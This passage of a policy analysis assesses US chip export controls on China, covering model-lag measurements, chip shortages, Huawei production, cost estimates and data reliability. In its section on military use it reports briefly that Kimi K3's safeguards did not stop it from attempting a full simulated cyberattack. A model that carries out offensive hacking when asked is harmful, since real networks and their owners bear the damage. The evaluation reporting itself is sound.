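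This argument is convincing for V3, but defenders of the controls can't rely on it indefinitely. By late 2026 an H800 was at least three years old, and Chinese models were still close to the frontier.

CSIS also denies that V3's efficiency was surprising. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. On that trend, a developer could have matched it 21 months later with:

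2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3^1.75 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek's V3 used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly that amount, but it was a much better model than GPT-4. An updated version scored 136.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 125.8 for GPT-4. DeepSeek therefore beat the trend, and CSIS slightly understates its achievement.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that efficiency doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because a more intelligent system is so valuable that companies spend whatever they save on training a better one. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but the rapid growth of AI chip sales since then supports his claim about demand. CSIS adds that DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could apply them to far larger clusters.

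CSIS replies to Zhang that every AI company was already pursuing efficiency, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with it since before the controls. That is true in general, but the evidence that DeepSeek used H800s is that it designed its methods around slow links, which suggests that the 2022 rule did steer its research. That doesn't show that DeepSeek would have achieved less with faster links, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, evidently didn't think it would have. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

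Lennart Heim replied in the same ChinaTalk interview that controls affect how many chips a country can get over the years but don't stop it from training a model today. Training a leading system then took around 20,000 chips, which a Chinese company could still get. Heim said future systems might take millions, and the gap could then widen again. There are now two years of measurements to check this against.

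### How far behind are Chinese models?

The usual measure is how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. On Epoch AI's index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months in data through December 2025. The series has no baseline from before the controls, so it cannot show whether the first rule had any effect.

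The US government makes its own measurements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2025) found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model of its time, but behind the American leaders. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its method comes from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and fits an ability to each model and a difficulty to each task so that:

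probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On the scale it reports, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI notes that the benchmarks DeepSeek chose would put V4 Pro only about two months behind. DeepSeek itself wrote that the model trailed by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI's own figure is the better one, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results and included tests that no developer could have trained on. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, so it isn't a disinterested judge of Chinese models.

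Other evaluators compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap is an upper limit on China's lag, which would be smaller if a Chinese company had a better closed model. Epoch AI puts the average open-weight lag since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

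In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly longer lag for a newer model.

| Source | Models compared | Subject | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
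| Epoch AI | Chinese and American | General | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | General | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | General | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed | Cybersecurity | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
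| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag has not widened as Heim thought it might. Raschka puts it on the day of release at 130 days for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that it has shrunk. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next release, so the 64 days had become 93 by December. All these comparisons use publicly available models, and American laboratories may have had better ones in-house.

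A shorter lag also doesn't have to mean a smaller difference in ability, so the two measures can give different answers about whether China is catching up. In December 2025 the best American model on Epoch AI's index was almost 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one. Since January 2026 closed models have led open ones by a similar gap, 8 points on average, although the average lag was only four months. American models have been improving faster, so each month of lag represents a larger difference in ability than it used to.

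Percentage differences can mislead because the best models all score close to the maximum on an old test. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, under a headline about near parity, that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but they got 44% and 78% on CAISI's private programming test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time. They also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that American companies charge for. If they are right, the benchmarks of early 2025 exaggerated how close China was, and China has made more practical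 progress since then than the lags suggest.

Some developers that face no chip restrictions are further behind. Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips, released the best American open-weight model in December 2026, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind the frontier. Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in spring 2025, below the 139.4 of Alibaba's Qwen3. A model's lag depends on talent, money and strategy as well as chips, so it is a poor measure of the effect of chip controls.

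### A small gap in models, a large gap in computing

Training one good model takes a tiny part of a country's computing power. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If somebody could run all the chips inside China at the end of 2025 together, at 40% of their peak speed, the job would take:

4 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1.8 million × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 5,600 seconds ≈ 94 minutes

Nobody could do this, because the chips belong to many owners in many places. But the result shows why a national shortage need not prevent a single training run. Even training Grok 4, which used about 125 times as much compute, would take only eight days on this imaginary cluster. It would take about four and a half months on Huawei's Horinger data centre alone, if Huawei's chips could also sustain 40%.

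More training compute doesn't reliably produce a better model, either. xAI used almost 90 times as much for Grok 3 as DeepSeek did for R1, yet the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, which probably explains some of how it matched Grok 3 with less training compute. Developers that are behind can also avoid some of the work by learning from published methods or by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Early DeepSeek models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT, which CSIS considers strong evidence of distillation.

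In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares computing power to production lines. A company with few lines can still build a flagship product, but it can't make many units or try out new designs. Even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train their best models, and use the rest to run experiments and serve customers. If AI systems come to work like remote employees, a country with ten times the computing power can run roughly ten times as many.

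Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. This is some evidence of a shortage of chips for serving customers, though lower prices and weaker demand for paid software in China would also reduce revenue.

Critics could fairly object that supporters of the controls have changed the standard for success. In 2023 BIS was worried about frontier models with military uses, and by that standard a lag of a few months is a disappointing result. Supporters now say that the real contest is over how widely each country can use AI. Heim, at least, was already asking whether China could serve users at scale before R1 came out. But he overestimated China's models, expecting them to match American capabilities in 2025, which they didn't do on Epoch AI's index.

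### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

DeepSeek had to stop new sign-ups when R1 became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a lack of computing power is a far more likely cause. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. These episodes fit the argument for controls well, but a popular product can also run short of chips without any controls, as happened in early 2025 when OpenAI had to limit the use of GPT-4.5.

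Better evidence comes from companies' plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power overseas. The effect on its lag is easy to work out:

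average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

If each new model trails the frontier by 64 days at release, the average lag is about five months when releases are six months apart and about eight months when they are a year apart. Moonshot's expectation is conditional, though, and the company has an interest in describing the damage as severe because it depends on rented American chips.

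According to the same report, Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November 2026. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027.

If the lag grows in 2027, some of the growth will come from the rule on rented chips and some from the safeguards. This will make the controls harder to judge, because public benchmarks can't separate the two effects. To separate them, outsiders would need to know how many chip-hours each developer lost and how much of its training data came from American models.

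### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Huang and others argue that banning American chips hands the Chinese market to Huawei and funds its progress. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports a September study that also concluded that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. Chinese commentators partly agree. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a long halt in H200 supplies could hasten the move to domestic chips. Another analyst, Chen Jing, said that chips from Huawei and Cambricon could already handle many of the jobs involved in running models.

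The experts in Tao's state newspaper article were less triumphant than readers might expect. Xiang Ligang expected the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. He also named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck. He thought China's opportunity lay in making practical AI cheap.

Export controls on finished chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while controls on memory and manufacturing equipment make those chips harder to produce. In 2026 Huawei could not meet the demand it already had, so banning another Nvidia chip would have added little to its output that year. The longer-term effect could be larger, because Huawei can invest its profits and developers who have to use its chips improve the software for them. Tao notes that a widely used open-source program for running models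 now supports DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Huawei systems.

Selling more American chips would probably also fail to stop China's push to make its own. Beijing set targets for home-made chips in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the first AI chip rule, and in 2026 it restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had allowed them. Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing distrusts American supplies because Washington has cut them off before. Both may be true, and no public data can show how hard China would have pushed without the controls.

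Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) is the most useful attempt to quantify the choice between looser and stricter controls. It projects the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all the computing power available to Chinese companies, under each policy and two outcomes for Chinese chip production. Under the looser policy, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, it enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and revokes the H200 licences.

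| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If strict controls have no effect on Chinese production, they leave the United States further ahead whether that production is strong or weak. If Huang is right that strict controls are what make Chinese production strong, then on Rhodium Group's numbers the US lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either strict or loose controls. Strict controls would still have given the United States a much larger lead in 2027. The added Chinese production could therefore cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but not reverse it, at least in computing power. These ratios leave out Nvidia's lost sales and any Chinese retaliation.

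The value of a temporary lead depends on how AI develops in the meantime. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of controls believe that AI systems that build their own successors will soon give the leader a decisive advantage, while Huang believes such systems will only continue ordinary progress. A lead of a few years would be enormously valuable if Anthropic is right and worth much less if Huang is.

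### The military yardstick

No public source measures whether military planning, weapons design or surveillance in China has slowed down. Procurement records show military and state-linked buyers still seeking small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips after 2022. The records show that these buyers wanted the chips and had some trouble getting them, but not which projects they delayed or dropped. Many military uses also need far fewer chips than a leading language model does.

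Tests of hacking ability come closest to measuring something of military value. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was well below the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

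Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days of the test. Once the weights were public, any army, including China's, could run the model on its own chips. For this kind of capability, the controls have at best given the United States a lead of some months.

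### The evidence on each yardstick

| Yardstick | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Access to chips | Smuggling and renting supply almost half of China's computing power; smuggled chips sell for up to twice the normal price | Controls made access slower and dearer but did not stop it |
| Share of world computing power | About 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to China and 72% to the United States | Probably a large effect, though weak Chinese investment explains some of the early gap |
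| Quality of models | Lags of roughly three to eight months, with no clear widening | Little visible effect so far |
| Cost to Chinese AI companies | Liang's complaint, paused sign-ups, Moonshot's expected delays | A real cost of unknown size |
| China's chip industry | Strong demand for Huawei's chips; output below 4% of Nvidia's in computing power | More demand but less ability to produce; net effect unclear |
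| Military use | Small purchases of restricted chips; Chinese models behind on hacking tests | Unknown |

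## How reliable are the public estimates, and can publishing them do harm?

Nearly all the public figures on China's AI chips go back to a few sources: Nvidia's financial reports, some newspaper investigations, a handful of court cases, and research firms that sell their most detailed data. Analysts combine these sources in different ways and often get similar results. This agreement is weaker support for the estimates than it looks, because the analysts rely on so much of the same evidence.

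### Few sources under many estimates

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales draws on Nvidia's quarterly revenue, what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and prices from press reports and analysts, including SemiAnalysis. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, this work does not replace paid industry research, because Epoch AI uses only the part of that research that analysts make public.

| Original source | What it supplies | Estimates that use it |
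|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's earnings reports and calls | Revenue, mix of products, sales to China | Epoch AI on sales; ChinaTalk on legal imports |
| Newspaper investigations of summer 2024 | Number of dealers, size of orders | CNAS and Epoch AI on smuggling; ChinaTalk, through CNAS |
| Supermicro indictment | Value of diverted servers | Epoch AI and ChinaTalk on smuggling |
| SemiAnalysis | Chip prices, Chinese memory output | Epoch AI on sales and on Huawei's production |

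A simple formula gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose three estimates are equally uncertain, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging the three is then worth as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

3 ÷ (1 + 2r)

The smuggling estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI are probably highly correlated, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both build on the CNAS estimate. Nobody has measured the correlation, but if it were 0.8, the three estimates together would provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

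One new document can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025. After news of the Supermicro case came out, Zakaria raised the lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000. If prosecutors had waited a few months, the published figure would have been almost a quarter lower.

Jensen Huang's disclosures provide a better test of Epoch AI's Nvidia figures. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close for Hopper and about 15% too low for Blackwell. The test is not fully independent, because Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's figures. It also tells us little about China, because Huang's figures exclude Chinese purchases.

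Epoch AI has to infer more for China. It knows of no separate revenue figures published by Nvidia for the A800 and H800, so it derives them from Nvidia's total Chinese sales at the time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership assumes that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20% of all A100s sold before the controls.

According to Epoch AI, the upper end of most 90% intervals in the sales data is about twice the lower end. For the smuggling interval, the upper end is more than five times the lower end.

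### A million H100-equivalents too many

On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents that it had counted twice in its ownership data. They made up about 5% of its world total, and removing them raised China's share by about 0.3 percentage points.

An error of this size in the best-known public dataset is a little alarming. But the mistake was easy to find, because the chips in the ownership data should add up to the total in the sales data, and Epoch AI publishes both. It also publishes its code and many of its assumptions in spreadsheets. Nobody outside SemiAnalysis can check its private smuggling data in a comparable way.

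Openness helps much less when data is missing. Epoch AI discloses that it assumes a detection rate of about 25% for smuggling, but nobody has the evidence to replace it with a better number. Explanations also go out of date. After adding smuggled chips, Epoch AI left a sentence in its methodology saying that it does not explicitly model them, even though the same document later describes how it estimates them.

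### Who pays, and who gains?

Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in stated amounts since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from the same funder.

Epoch AI also has paying clients, including OpenAI, the EU AI Office and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Its *Work with our experts* offers retainer clients answers within 24 hours. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

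These interests don't all favor the same policy. Coefficient Giving is concerned about the risks of advanced AI, which might make it welcome evidence for controls, while an owner of chip stocks might prefer more chip sales. Epoch AI replies that it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a project. It describes the stocks as part of a diversified portfolio that would earn more in the scenarios where its work matters most.

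Simple bias doesn't explain Epoch AI's results either. A high smuggling estimate suits people who want stricter enforcement, but its figure for Huawei's output in 2026 is more than four times the forecast by Grunewald, who favours controls.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to make striking claims. Its December 2026 article on smuggling repeatedly refers readers to data products the firm sells, and its predictions are behind a paywall. Nanos and colleagues respond to doubts about their private sources with public trade statistics. They call these statistics "infallible", but soon afterwards explain why such statistics never match. The firm also has a good reason to be careful, because subscribers who invest based on its numbers lose money if the numbers are wrong. But outsiders can't see how accurate the paid figures have been.

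Nvidia's revenue figures are more trustworthy than its remarks about smuggling because auditors check the revenue, whereas outsiders have only Nvidia's word that it counted every Megaspeed chip. Nvidia responds that investigators have already examined the Megaspeed claims and found nothing.

The public estimates rely so much on indictments that the US government can affect them without publishing any numbers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, says the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department stopped its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes an unnamed source saying that cases "died inside Commerce" and reports that investigators turned to the FBI.

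The Commerce Department replies that it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The same page notes that the Justice Department asked to take over the case, and that most of the account comes from unnamed officials. If these sources are right, officials knew of smuggling cases that never became public, and a count of indictments would miss them.

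### What does the government know?

BIS has information that no outsider can see. Exporters name their customers when they apply for licences, and H200 sellers must report their American shipments. BIS can also ask Nvidia for sales records, as it did in the Megaspeed case, and draw on intelligence.

The law keeps most licensing data confidential to protect companies' business information. After the 2022 rule, a commenter asked that any release of the data cover applications that were pending, heading for denial, returned without a decision or approved with restrictive conditions. In its reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned exceptions only for the relevant committees of Congress, so lawmakers can obtain figures that researchers can't.

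BIS also has limited means to investigate. CNAS wrote in June 2025 that the bureau's enforcement budget, about $55 million a year, had shrunk in real terms although its workload had grown greatly since 2022. The White House was asking Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

Officials almost certainly know more than outsiders about particular buyers and shipments, but there is little sign that they know much more about China's total computing power. ChinaTalk could only "hope that the U.S. secretly maintains a credible estimate". Kessler's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips was probably far too low as a forecast of deliveries, and BIS was still mapping Chinese rentals of Nvidia chips in August 2026. Intelligence agencies may have better figures that they don't share with Congress in public.

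### Do countries and smugglers hide more once someone counts them?

The best evidence of harm is China's restrictions on data in 2023. In May of that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had limited foreign access to Chinese databases partly because American think-tank reports had alarmed it. According to BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*, China's internet regulator had told data providers in March to restrict sensitive information.

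The Journal named CSET among the think tanks. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* confirms that the centre received notice that month of changes to its access to CNKI, a large database of Chinese academic work. ChinaTalk's *China's Data Crackdown* quotes the Journal's unnamed sources as saying that CNAS publications had also "rattled" Chinese leaders. One of these publications, testimony to a congressional commission in 2019, used open documents to describe the Chinese military's approach to AI.

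The restrictions also made older work harder to check. American agencies and think tanks had often cited Qichacha, a database of Chinese companies. From April 2023 Qichacha required a Chinese phone number, so many readers could no longer look up the evidence, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023).

But think-tank research was probably only one cause. Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reports that Wind, a financial data company, stopped giving foreign users some figures, such as home sales, in September 2022. This followed new Chinese data rules and came a month before the first chip rule. Beijing was also targeting foreign consultancies and had broadened its anti-spying law. China's withdrawal from the Top500 ranking fits this pattern, but its cause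 is no better documented.

The closure was only partial, since C4ADS and Costello were still finding Chinese procurement records for restricted Nvidia chips in 2026. Some of the information could also be bought. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) describes new opportunities for companies that sell Chinese open-source data. Their customers include American firms that need ownership and procurement records to comply with the US controls. Closing government databases can therefore make it harder for foreign companies to avoid selling to restricted buyers.

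There is no similar evidence that Chinese AI developers became more secretive because analysts counted their chips. The developers often leave their hardware out of technical reports, but a company with smuggled chips would have reason to do so anyway.

One might reasonably worry that publishing estimates could teach smugglers what investigators can see. Anyone who reads that a high average price per server exposed a suspicious trade route could declare a lower price next time. But so far this is only an argument. The press reports that CNAS used for the first detailed estimate already described smugglers labelling shipments as tea or toys.

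Many chip sellers in China operate openly. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found in November 2026 that, after more than two years of press investigations, companies still advertised restricted Nvidia chips on their websites and in catalogues. Some claimed to resell them to Russia through Hong Kong warehouses. Reselling the chips is legal within China, so published estimates give these sellers little reason to stop advertising. The risk that evaders will learn from the estimates how to avoid detection is greater outside China, where a company can lose its supply if it is identified.

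### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A wrong forecast can also do harm. Press reports connect the forecast of "a few million" Huawei chips with the decision to sell the H200, which is some evidence of such harm, though President Trump had other reasons to approve the sales. Readers may also forget how little evidence a forecast rests on. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* notes that its specifications for the B30A came from media speculation and that the real chip might differ. Ratios calculated from such specifications are much easier to repeat in a meeting than the note about the specifications' source.

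If officials act on a forecast, we may never find out whether it was right. The Institute for Progress predicted what would happen to the American lead if Nvidia sold the B30A to China. The government didn't allow the sales, so that part of the prediction was never tested. If officials always heed a forecaster's warnings, the forecaster can be badly wrong for years without anyone being able to prove it. This is a general point about forecasting, though, and there is only weak evidence that this forecast changed the decision.

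### What publication makes possible

Public data lets outsiders check official promises. An exporter seeking an H200 licence has to show that its sales won't reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes testing this by calculating how much memory, packaging and silicon wafer the chips use.

For example, each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and each of Nvidia's newer B300s contains 288. The memory in 900,000 H200s, the ceiling Introl calculated for China, would be enough for:

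900,000 × 141 ÷ 288 ≈ 440,000 B300s

Those B300s would have the computing power of about a million H100s. If memory limits Nvidia's output, selling China the full allowance would therefore make other customers lose at least as much computing power as China gained. If Nvidia has memory to spare, they could lose almost none. The public can't determine which is true, but it can ask the exporter for the relevant figure.

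Allied governments use the same work. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* lists consultations for the EU AI Office and Britain's technology department, and paid work on computing trends for Britain's research agency ARIA. Members of Congress can demand some licensing data, but they need published figures to argue about it in an open hearing.

CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argues more broadly for openness, because ignorance makes miscalculation and conflict more likely when each country sees the other as hostile. CNAS was defending its own access to data, but the point also applies to chips. An American official who overestimates Huawei may allow too many chip sales, and one who overestimates smuggling may treat every buyer in Malaysia as a front for smugglers.

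On the evidence so far, publishing national totals does more good than harm. The case for publishing is weaker when a report would identify a source that a government can shut off or a method that works only if smugglers don't know about it.

### Better data, and what it would reveal

Smuggled chips and rented chips are the two least certain parts of ChinaTalk's total. If the errors in its four components are independent, exact data on either one would narrow the total's 90% interval by roughly a quarter, while exact data on both would narrow it by about two-thirds. Data on only one helps much less because the other would still account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

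Reports from cloud companies could supply the data on rentals. ChinaTalk wants the government to adopt a "Know Your Customer" rule, proposed by the Biden administration in January 2024, that would require cloud providers to identify their customers. The rule would help most with smaller providers, whose business with Chinese customers is the least understood.

CoreWeave, an American cloud company, shows how much disclosure can help. It published its number of chips and its power capacity when it prepared to go public, and it has since updated the power figures. From these, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave was running 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000, or about 3% either way.

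Under the November 2026 rule, BIS will get some information on large Chinese rentals from licence applications. The public estimates would improve only if BIS published totals, which it could do without naming any customer.

Location checks would help with smuggling. CNAS suggests software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China, and BIS could require such proof as a condition of importing chips. One way is to time how long the chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go there and back, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip is not in China.

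The owner of a smuggled chip would presumably not reply. BIS would then know which chips had not responded and who had sold them, but not where they were. Some of these chips would be broken or switched off, so the total would be an upper limit on smuggling among chips with the software. It would not include older chips without the software.

CNAS also proposes that companies notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. BIS could then identify the last known owner of a missing chip, provided earlier owners had reported truthfully.

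Rewards for informants could expose schemes that leave no accurate paperwork. CNAS wants to copy the US securities regulator's programme, which has paid out $2.2 billion since 2011. Each reward is 10 to 30% of the penalty, so the tips led to penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. Rewards for reporting chip smuggling would also test the assumed detection rate of 25%. If generous rewards produced few new cases, the true rate would probably be above 25%.

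Customs offices could improve the data more cheaply by giving AI servers their own category. AI servers now share one with ordinary servers, so the gap Juniewicz found gives only an upper limit on smuggled chips. Recording both where a server was made and where it was last shipped from would remove another cause of mismatches that is unrelated to smuggling.

Neither change would catch a false declaration. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers with AI chips (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The paperwork described the servers as electric components.
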